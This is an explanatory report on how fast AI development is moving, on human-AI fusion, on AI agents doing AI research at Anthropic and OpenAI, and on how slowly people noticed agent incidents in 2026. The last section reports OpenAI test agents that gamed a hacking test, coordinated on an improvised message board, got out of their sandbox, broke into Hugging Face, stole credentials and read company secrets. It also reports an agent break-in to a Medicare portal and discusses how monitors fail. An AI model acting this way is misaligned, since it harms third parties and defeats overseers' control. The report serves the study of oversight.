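# Human control over the pace of AI development, and the merging of human and machine intelligence

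## What controlling the pace of AI means, and three kinds of human-AI fusion

Control over the pace of AI development is people's ability to decide how fast AI becomes more capable. A company can exercise this control by holding back a release, and a government can do so by attaching conditions to one. Human-AI fusion is any arrangement in which a human and a machine share thinking so closely that nobody can credit the result to either alone. If AI systems improve faster than people can examine them, people can slow their development or try to become faster themselves by joining with the machines.

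Dario Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. He runs one of those companies, Anthropic, so he has both an inside view and an interest in the claim. Those who find this too fast propose pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work and institutions can keep up. They want to protect human oversight, which is people's ability to see what an AI system or its developer is doing, judge it and stop it in time. Oversight depends on pace because finding a fault after the damage is done doesn't count as oversight.

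### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is an AI model that is among the most capable of its time. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence to which over 100 experts contributed, describes how developers build one. They first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pretraining, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside it. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model with broad knowledge but little refinement.

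Developers train the base model further to prepare it for use. They show it chosen examples and reward outputs that people prefer or that a program can verify, such as a correct proof or working code. They alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications. Then they add filters, web access, and the software tools that turn a model into an AI agent, which carries out a task over many steps. Finally, they deploy it to their own staff or to customers, and keep monitoring and updating it.

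Internal deployment matters for pace because a company can use a model in its own research before anyone outside has tried it. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than their public ones. A rule that applies only at release would not cover this internal use. A rule about chips or training data would apply much earlier, at pretraining, but nobody yet knows then what the finished model can do.

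Developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and if training costs keep multiplying by about 3.5 each year, the largest training runs will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. Few organisations can pay this much, so regulators have few developers to watch, but independent scientists cannot afford to check the work by repeating it.

### Three ways to lose control

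People use "loss of control" for at least three different situations. In the most familiar one, a developer cannot control its own system. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies safety engineering to the problem, quotes two official definitions. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI uses the term for risks from humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 International AI Safety Report reserves it for systems that operate "outside of anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control". The second definition is narrower. If an agent escaped its closed test environment on a Friday and engineers shut it off on the Monday, the company lost control under the European definition, because it could not reliably direct the agent, but probably not under the Report's, because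 there was a way to regain control.

People disagree about how seriously to take the graver version. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) finds only "weak plausibility" for such scenarios. It still recommends continuing to monitor the component abilities that would enable them, because models are becoming more autonomous. It also argues that oversight bodies need to know how good the evidence is for each risk, because they have limited resources to divide among several. That seems fair, though evidence about today's agents is only a limited guide to their successors.

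Both definitions assume we know what control is. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticise the literature for mostly skipping this question. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, or "set and get goals" for short. This excludes outcomes that happen whatever anyone does, such as the sunrise. We then always have to ask who is in control (a person, an organised group, humanity) and at what level, since someone can lose control of a detail but keep control of more important things. On this view, people can also lose control without any machine gaining it. For example, if litigants swamp a court with AI-generated fake evidence, the judges can no longer do their job.

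Under this broader notion, the complaint that a society cannot control its developers makes sense. Chin and colleagues describe control as a loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and a government that faces AI companies has trouble with each. It senses poorly because developers withhold much of what they know about the data they used, the safety problems that arose and the results of internal tests. Deciding is hard because evidence about risks comes in slowly. Acting early may entrench rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed, a problem Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma. Intervening is slow, and Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello to another tree. In Chin and colleagues' scheme, a law that comes a year too late is a failed intervention even if every company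 obeys it.

It may also be impossible to slow the competition among developers. A firm that delays a model for more testing risks losing customers to a less careful rival, and the harm from skipped tests often falls on third parties. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that the problem was insoluble. Even if every government understood and feared the danger, he wrote, the advantages of automation are so compelling that a ban "merely assures that someone else will get them first". Chin and colleagues offer a less final diagnosis, that a group can lose control because it is unable to "come together" and choose a goal at all. Groups sometimes overcome this. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, although Bengio and colleagues find limited evidence about how well these work in the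 long run.

Losing control of AI developers, or of the competition among them, means losing control over pace, and this can happen even when AI systems obey. A company's model could do exactly what its engineers ask, including helping to build the next model. When AI systems improve their successors, the process is called recursive self-improvement, and it is "full" when no human takes part. Regulators might learn of the new model only when it goes on sale, and a rival might then drop a month of testing to catch up. A better off-switch would not have helped at any point. An obedient model might even make this problem worse, since it is more useful to developers competing with each other.

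### Three forms of fusion

One kind of human-AI fusion uses a brain-computer interface, which reads brain activity or stimulates the brain and links it directly to a computer. For example, a man who cannot speak after a stroke might use electrodes in his brain to select letters on a screen. Software can then complete the words, so he writes a sentence without choosing every letter in it.

Habitual thinking with an AI needs no surgery. For example, an office worker might open a chatbot before writing any difficult letter. She has it propose an argument, argues with it, keeps half of what it proposed, and by the evening can't say which points were hers. Part of this is cognitive offloading, which means using a tool for mental work one would otherwise do oneself. People have long done this with shopping lists. Some philosophers would go further and count the tool as part of her mind.

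People also make some decisions jointly with a machine or hand them over to it. For example, a benefits officer might open a claim that a program has marked as probable fraud. She may check the mark against the file, or confirm it because forty more files are waiting. Either way, she is a human in the loop, a person who must review or approve a machine's output before it takes effect. If she confirms too easily, she shows automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Chin and colleagues mention a similar real case, in which AI wrongly flagged benefits applicants in the Netherlands for fraud.

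Joint decisions and decisions left to the program are hard to tell apart in practice, so it makes sense to study them together. The officer who confirms everything has arguably not fused with the program, since we could credit her decisions to it alone. But the paperwork looks the same whether she checks or not, and she may overestimate how much she checks.

### Licklider, Good and Vinge

The idea of people and computers thinking as a unit is about as old as interactive computing. J. C. R. Licklider took the title of *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960) from biology, where a fig tree and the insect that pollinates it cannot live without each other. He distinguished symbiosis from existing tools that merely extend a person's arm or eye, and from existing, nearly automatic systems in which people do whatever the designers could not automate and "are there more to help than to be helped". A benefits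 officer who rubber-stamps a computer's decisions is in a similar position to the people in those systems.

In 1957 Licklider recorded his own working hours and found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. He admitted that one man was an inadequate sample, but he drew from it a division of labour in which computers would do the routine work and people would set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results. He said people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he expected many human and computer contributions to blend so completely that analysts could not neatly separate them.

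Licklider conceded that the partnership would not last for ever and that in the distant future machines would do the thinking alone. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking by themselves until 1980. Licklider calculated that this left five years to develop symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

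In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Irving John Good (1965) gives a reason why such an interim might end abruptly. In the passage that Vinge later quoted, Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. (The usual term is now superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task.) Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, the machine could design better machines, and those could design better ones still. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

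The argument has a gap. Even if a machine is better than we are at design, each improvement may be harder to achieve than the last, so that the gains dwindle. Vinge saw a similar possibility. If nobody managed to automate the complexity of hardware design, performance would level off and runaway improvement would never happen. Good also got the date wrong, since he thought the machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. His proviso has aged better, that the machine would be the last invention people need make if it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good thought that human survival depended on building the machine early, and he left it to the machine to solve the problem of control.

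Vinge's essay presented fusion, alongside Good's machine, as another way to reach superhuman intelligence. He wrote that such intelligence might come from computers, from large networks together with their users, from interfaces so intimate that the user counts as superhuman, or from biology. He called the network and interface routes Intelligence Amplification, and thought they were probably much easier than AI alone because the hardest development problems are already solved in humans. He wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

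All three forms of fusion appear among his projects. He thought a brain link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help some stroke patients, and he guessed that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could already get the top score on any written intelligence test. He found decision support systems too much like oracles, because he thought the user should guide the program as well as take its advice.

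Vinge had hoped that amplification would be the safer approach, but he admitted that he could not show it. One of his reviewers pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Vinge added that humans evolved to treat competition as deadly, so a mind built from nothing might be kinder than an enhanced human one.

### How pace and fusion bear on each other

The most hopeful view is that fusion would let people keep up with AI. Vinge imagines a person shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. Vinge concluded that we could not confine a fast machine. But if the jailers fail because they are slow, one obvious answer is to make them faster, and Elon Musk has defended brain implants on roughly these grounds. The human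 half of the pair may still be the slow half, though. Licklider knew about this mismatch and proposed that one computer divide its time among many users. That saves money, but it doesn't help a person whose rival no longer waits for human approval.

Fusion could also be another way to lose control. Chin and colleagues list risks such as people's decision-making skills fading after long use of AI, and decisions being handed to machines where this does harm. Many small replacements could add up to gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence with no single takeover. Fusion would then weaken the human judgement it was supposed to speed up. The evidence is thin, however. Bengio and colleagues report the argument that weaker decision skills could impair people's ability to oversee AI in critical sectors, but they call such society-wide effects highly speculative, partly because few studies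 have followed users for long.

Time pressure may also lead people into fusion with machines, whether or not anyone thinks it wise. Licklider expected a corporation president to take up symbiosis only as a hobby, since business left time for briefings and conferences. He thought a military commander, who could not count on more than ten minutes for a critical decision, would use the machine if it worked. If time pressure is the main cause, faster AI development puts more people in the commander's position, and slowing it would give some of them more time to decide. But Bengio and colleagues observe that people also delegate to AI because it is convenient. Giving reviewers extra time could show which matters more. If they accept the machine's answers just as readily, haste is not the reason, and slowing AI development would not by itself restore their judgement.

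## AI systems doing AI research at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI now give their AI models much of the work of building the next ones. The worry is that AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research further. People don't get any faster at reading code or judging experiments, so each new model leaves them more to check and less time to check it. Even a single jump in speed would strain them. More alarmingly, the process could keep accelerating on its own. Whether it does depends on how quickly good ideas run out.

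### When the feedback sustains itself

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a family of models to work out when AI progress would speed itself up, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and when the gains would dwindle. They start from an equation for innovation in general that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995. For AI software it reads:

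dS/dt = k · R^λ · S^(1−β)

S is the level of the software, which is higher when a developer needs less computing to train a model of a given ability. By one measure, S rose 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, doubling about every nine months. The left-hand side, dS/dt, is the speed at which S improves. R is the research effort, and k is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) measures how strongly progress depends on effort. If λ is 1, twice the effort gives twice the progress. If it is lower, twice the effort gives less than twice the progress, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work or queue for the same computers. The exponent β (beta) measures how much harder improvements become as the software gets better. If β is zero, a team of constant size improves the software by the same percentage every year.

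While people do the research, R grows slowly, and any β above zero lowers the percentage growth rate. In agriculture and semiconductors, for example, steady progress has required more and more research effort.

If AI does all the research, R equals S, and software that is twice as good does twice as much research on the same computers. The equation becomes dS/dt = k · S^(1+λ−β), and the percentage growth rate is k · S^(λ−β), which rises as S grows only if λ exceeds β. Each time S doubles, that rate changes by a factor of 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last.

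For example, suppose AI does all the research and the first doubling takes 12 months. If each doubling takes 0.8 times as long as the one before, five doublings take about 40 months, and in theory infinitely many would be complete by month 60. If each takes 1.2 times as long, five doublings take about 89 months and progress keeps slowing.

Full automation therefore isn't enough for an explosion, and it isn't strictly necessary for acceleration, since AI that does only part of the research also feeds back into it. People use "recursive self-improvement" for several of these situations. In a note by METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI capabilities, two of the paper's authors write that some people use the term for any feedback at all and others only for fully autonomous growth. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask whether there is "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress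 would speed up even if nobody added researchers or chips.

In their fuller model, better software affects further research through two loops. It gives researchers a better or worse starting point for the next improvement, and it makes AI models more capable, so they help more with the research. The strength of the second loop is the product of two numbers: the percentage by which capability rises when software improves by 1 per cent, and the percentage by which software research speeds up when capability rises by 1 per cent. If either number is close to zero, so is the loop's strength. Acceleration sustains itself only if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1.

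### What automating part of the work achieves

Until AI does everything, the work that remains with people limits the speed of the whole. If a share a of the work runs s times faster and the rest runs as before, the whole runs

1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

times faster. With 80 per cent of the work running ten times faster, that comes to about 3.6. Even if AI did its 80 per cent instantly, the whole would run only five times faster, because the remaining fifth would take as long as ever. Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 account of the company's own research, mentions an instance of it, since human review of code has become a bottleneck there.

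In the formula, a is a share of the time that the work used to take, whereas companies tend to publish AI's share of the code. Anthropic's Claude models wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Suppose researchers used to spend 30 per cent of their time writing code, and AI now does 80 per cent of that work instantly. Then a is 0.24, and research goes only about 1.3 times as fast, because the researchers still have to choose problems, wait for experiments and work out whether a result is real.

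The amount of code engineers produce is also a poor measure of their productivity. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, guessed that AI makes engineers less than twice as productive even when it writes 90 per cent of their code, because it lets people easily generate a lot of code of very low value. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but the company thinks this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

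The formula can also miss gains, because it assumes that people keep doing the same list of tasks. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. This work has some value, but presumably less than four years of an engineer's salary, or Anthropic would have paid someone to do it.

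Besides people, Cunningham and colleagues name as possible bottlenecks high-quality data and the computing power needed to run experiments, run the AI researchers and train the new model. An AI that thinks of a hundred good experiments a day gains little if the chips can run only five. But a company that earns more from better AI can buy more chips, which can loosen some of these limits.

### How much of the research AI does

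Nearly all the evidence comes from the companies. According to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, public knowledge of automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". The releases have since become more detailed but are still voluntary.

In September 2026 Anthropic published a figure that comes closer to the *a* in the formula. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, which runs from no AI involvement (level 0) to full autonomy (level 5). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Claude "leads" a task at level 4, where it can complete most of the task from a high-level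 prompt while a person supervises. Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It at least collaborated on more than 90 per cent, meaning it could do large portions of a task under close human direction. It did none of the work fully autonomously.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how Anthropic built the index. The company took about 15,000 tasks from its July 2026 work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at various levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carry out each kind of task, and separate Claude models assigned the levels. Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies lack a standard method and that having AI judge AI's work is risky, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A judge that is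 always slightly generous would distort the index's value more than its trend. But the trend may look steeper than the underlying change, because a task counts in full once it crosses the level 4 threshold and not at all before then.

In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI says it now has an "automated research intern", a system that people can direct to do clearly specified pieces of research, some of which would take a skilled person a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent time for every day of human work. Before June, agents had worked less time in total than humans. The median researcher, ranked by use, was consuming more than $600 of AI output a day at OpenAI's customer prices.

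These figures measure how much the agents are used, so failed work counts as much as successful work. OpenAI also reports that each active experimenter ran more experiments in August than in any earlier month on record, but its computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be credited to AI. OpenAI's breakdown of the agents' output by type of work is more informative. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of that output, and people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

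### How good the research is

AI does best when someone else has set the goal and a program can score the result. With each release, Anthropic gives the new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code 4 times faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026.

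Anthropic warns that 52 is not a real-world speed-up, because the result depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved. METR tried a similar task with much less room for improvement, the NanoGPT speedrun, a public project to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Its contributors had already achieved a 33-fold speed-up in 82 steps. The Decoder reports that METR gave six AI models a highly optimised record from March 2026 as a starting point, with a budget of up to $10,000, and that they made only small contributions. By METR's very uncertain estimate, people had worked about 16 hours for each 1 per cent gain in speed, and two leading contributors said most of the time went on ideas that failed.

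*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps with the apple harvest. The robot clears the low branches quickly, and after that the harvest depends on whoever can reach the high ones. An early burst of results from agents therefore doesn't reliably show how much the same agents will add later. How much each new model raises the difficulty of the problems agents can solve matters more, but Anthropic's test doesn't measure this.

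Anthropic has also let agents run a whole project, on whether a weak AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much researchers could narrow the performance gap between the weak supervisor and the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-scale models.

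A model's ability to choose the next research step without a score to guide it is harder to test. Anthropic collected 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a detour. It gave Claude models the session up to that point and asked them for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice. The best model's suggestion was judged better 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026. But the researchers had chosen badly in these cases. In 127 others, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions were judged better only about 20 per cent of the time. Models have therefore become useful for catching wrong turns, but following their suggestions would also lead researchers to abandon many good choices.

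An outside test found a similar gap. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but the judges had no stake in how the agents did.

In reply to the objection that AI lacks research judgement, Anthropic argues that breakthroughs are rare and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. It says agents are already good at this work, and each researcher can steer far more of it than before. The formula for partial automation partly supports Anthropic here. If choosing directions takes up only 5 per cent of the work, the total speed-up can be at most 20 times, which would still be alarming. But this assumes that people can choose as quickly as agents produce results. If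 agents return twenty times as many results, someone has to decide which of them to believe, and the human share of the work grows again.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50 per cent. METR hires programmers, times them on a set of tasks, and then gives the same tasks to AI models. One task, speeding up a program for testing trading strategies, takes a person about eight hours. The newsletter Understanding AI puts the horizon at two seconds for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, and around three hours for GPT-5. Anthropic calculates that horizons have been doubling roughly every four months, down from every seven.

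The best models are nearly too capable for METR to measure with its present tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 has a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. For Claude Mythos Preview, METR could give only a lower bound of 16 hours, about the most its tasks can measure. Once a model solves almost every task in a test, the results can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200. Charts that extend the trend to weeks or months are forecasts that METR has no tasks to check.

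A 12-hour horizon also doesn't mean that a model can do any 12-hour job. METR needs tasks with a clear goal and a result that it can score, and real work often has neither. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. He argues that the tasks agents reliably finish in real work are much shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. The gap is also widening, as the length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80 per cent success rate grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied.

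In OpenAI's September figures, AI success rates on researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. But someone had to intervene at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Tasks of that length are well within the time horizon METR reports for the best models.

The success rate in Naam's data can stay flat even as agents improve, because staff choose which tasks to give them and assign harder ones as they get better. Sorting tasks by how long a person would need only partly solves this problem, since one four-hour task may be much messier than another. Naam also makes little use of Anthropic's data, because the company has not released comparable detail. His case against extrapolating METR's trend in a straight line is strong, but it leaves open how much faster research goes when people steer the agents.

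### Whether AI progress has sped up

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that also relied on a staff survey, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because it was small and partly because people are bad at estimating how much AI helps them. METR added that the report had overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before full automation.

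Even if each researcher did produce four times as much, AI progress would not be four times faster, because the supply of chips for experiments would not have grown to match. Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling its overall progress this way would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research disagreed in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* and guessed that speeding up labour about fivefold would be enough.

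In the model's terms, Anthropic and Redwood disagree about λ. Anthropic's estimate that doubling the rate of progress takes a 40-fold increase in research effort implies a λ of about 0.19, while Redwood's estimate of a fivefold increase implies about 0.43. A true fourfold gain would then make progress about 1.3 times as fast on Anthropic's estimate and about 1.8 times as fast on Redwood's.

By the autumn the estimates had risen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly able to build the next generation. In November METR published an investigation for which Anthropic had given it deep access. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's staff were surprised to find that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast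 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI's own work on AI was probably responsible for most of the difference.

This is the best evidence so far that the feedback is real, but outsiders can check only part of it. The acceleration is clear only with Anthropic's unreleased models included. From the public models alone, one could still argue for a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. METR reports no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Sceptics would most want to read the analysis of bottlenecks, but Anthropic redacted it from the public version.

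The cause of an acceleration is also hard to identify. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to rise about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, before agents could do much research. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer, and with more use of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. METR's comparison begins at about that point, so it largely excludes the earlier jump. But if human researchers found another training method as effective as reinforcement learning, the chart would show a similar acceleration.

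A doubled pace also does not show that the acceleration will sustain itself. When AI starts to do research, R rises and progress jumps, but if β exceeds λ, growth then slows with each further doubling. Cunningham and colleagues try to estimate whether the industry's acceleration is self-sustaining. They calculate that it is if one more point on Epoch's index makes AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they estimate that the actual gain since the launch of coding agents has been about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, research productivity doubles every eight points, rather than the five needed for acceleration to sustain itself.

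They therefore conclude that feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but the gain per point has been growing, and they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. In their METR note, two of them call the calibration "very loose". Their published estimate also predates the November investigation, and a new estimate may well be higher. It seems reasonable to believe that AI has made AI research substantially faster, and that nobody yet knows whether the acceleration would continue without more chips and people.

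In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, also from November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposes perplexity as a common yardstick. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text it has not seen, and lower is better. On OpenAI's main test set, its logarithm fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4, and is now below 0.8. This measure would be harder for a company to outgrow than a set of exam questions, but it covers only pretraining, so pacing AI by perplexity alone could miss large gains in ability. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz points out that perplexity barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model could do far more.

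### What is left for people to check

In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI's internal results give him "a strong expectation" that the present speed could last into recursive self-improvement. Readers can't examine those results, and a company about to raise money has reasons to sound confident. But he also believes, inconveniently for his employer, that no company has solved alignment (getting AI to try to do the right thing by human standards) or monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

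He worries that reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, works less well for monitoring as models improve. OpenAI relies on this method, and it avoids rewarding or punishing the reasoning itself so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. But as models improve, they mix their reasoning with messages to people and other agents, which OpenAI does have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can solve more problems without writing any out. If he is right, human checking fails to speed up with the research, and the best tool for it also gets worse.

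Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jack Clark and others gave a related warning in a September 2026 paper. They cited tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could automate months-long research projects by mid-2028. Naam's objection applies to such dates, since projects of that length are far longer than any METR can measure. It applies less to the claim that people should prepare, which would hold even if the date were several years too early.

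Kelsey Piper (2026) argues in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan* that Anthropic and OpenAI intend to have less oversight. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and both companies want to hand as much research as possible to AI. Piper concludes that people will end up reading AI-written reports about experiments run by AI, because they won't have enough attention to follow so many agents. She imagines a research director who has barely finished one report on a new generation of models when the next arrives.

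Anthropic's figures support her point about attention. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were working on its most-used internal platform at any one time, and they made more than a billion decisions that month. A monitoring system checked each action before the agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards and flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reached a person.

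Fifty careful readings might be enough if they were the right fifty, much as a tax office can deter fraud without auditing everyone. But AI selects what people read, so they depend on it to show them where it has gone wrong. If the number of agents grows tenfold while the number of human readers stays the same, the readers will see a tenth of the share they see now.

The companies would dispute the word "plan". OpenAI says its automated researcher should work under human supervision, and that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily something to pursue. It also argues that an automated researcher could work on safety. Pachocki wants people to remain part of the process, but he writes of "finding ways" to achieve this, which suggests nobody has found them yet. Piper describes the companies' goal accurately, but whether it amounts to losing control depends on supervision methods they have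 yet to invent.

Pachocki also says OpenAI keeps going because he sees automated research as the only way to stay at the frontier. He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common, but slowing work on one model may not slow the company. In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on Astra, its most capable class of model, after early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59 per cent, but researchers offset about 85 per cent of the drop by moving computing power to other models. Anthropic's proposed waiting period before a new model is allowed to help build the next one could have the same problem, because researchers could still use the older models and the chips.

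## How long it took to notice what AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI found out nine days after the break-in began. One way to judge human oversight is to measure how long people take to notice what an agent has done, respond to it and warn those affected. Several incidents from 2026 have dates precise enough for this measurement.

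### What the agents did to Hugging Face

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. In each task, an agent must use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it got in. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no internet access.

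Some of the tasks were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Agents stuck on these looked for ways to cheat and found they could leave notes for each other on an internal system that supplied them with software. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed there.

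METR and Redwood Research investigated jointly, with three researchers working at OpenAI for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, about 1,200 of which joined the improvised message board. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others, with little of their budget left, ruined their own chances of passing to run experiments for the group.

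OpenAI's technical report describes the agents as looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to know how the test was scored. The agents already had a universal way to produce correct flags, developed in less than four hours, as Greenblatt (2026) notes in a summary for Redwood. But they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and they hoped that records of other test runs at Hugging Face would show them how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

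Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes one agent that held off running code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. The rest ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, and copied four private code repositories.

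### When each company found out

OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. In late May one of its teams saw an agent using an earlier version of the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted security staff, who traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had crashed the internal system, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They rebuilt the system with tighter controls and restarted the tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet early the next day.

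Hugging Face noticed the attack first and cut off the agents' access on 13 July, a little over two days after they got in. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, describes an intrusion by an autonomous agent system, but Hugging Face didn't know whose model was behind it. OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was safe.

By 19 July the agents were also attacking OpenAI's own systems, and at 12:03 UTC a tool alerted the company to odd activity there. Responders began to stop the test runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, the agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and took control of a machine outside their sandbox. On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face about them. The two companies then realized they were investigating the same attack, and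 OpenAI told the public about it on 21 July.

OpenAI says its current monitoring, which reads the models' chain of thought, would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI had used such monitors elsewhere but not on these tests. The claim is plausible, though it is easier to catch an incident when you already know what happened. An earlier alert might not have prevented the breach, since staff had received an alert two weeks before it and let the run continue.

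### Medicare and the other incidents

Early on 19 June, Australian time, another OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The portal held aggregate figures rather than patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts that the government released in November to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September.

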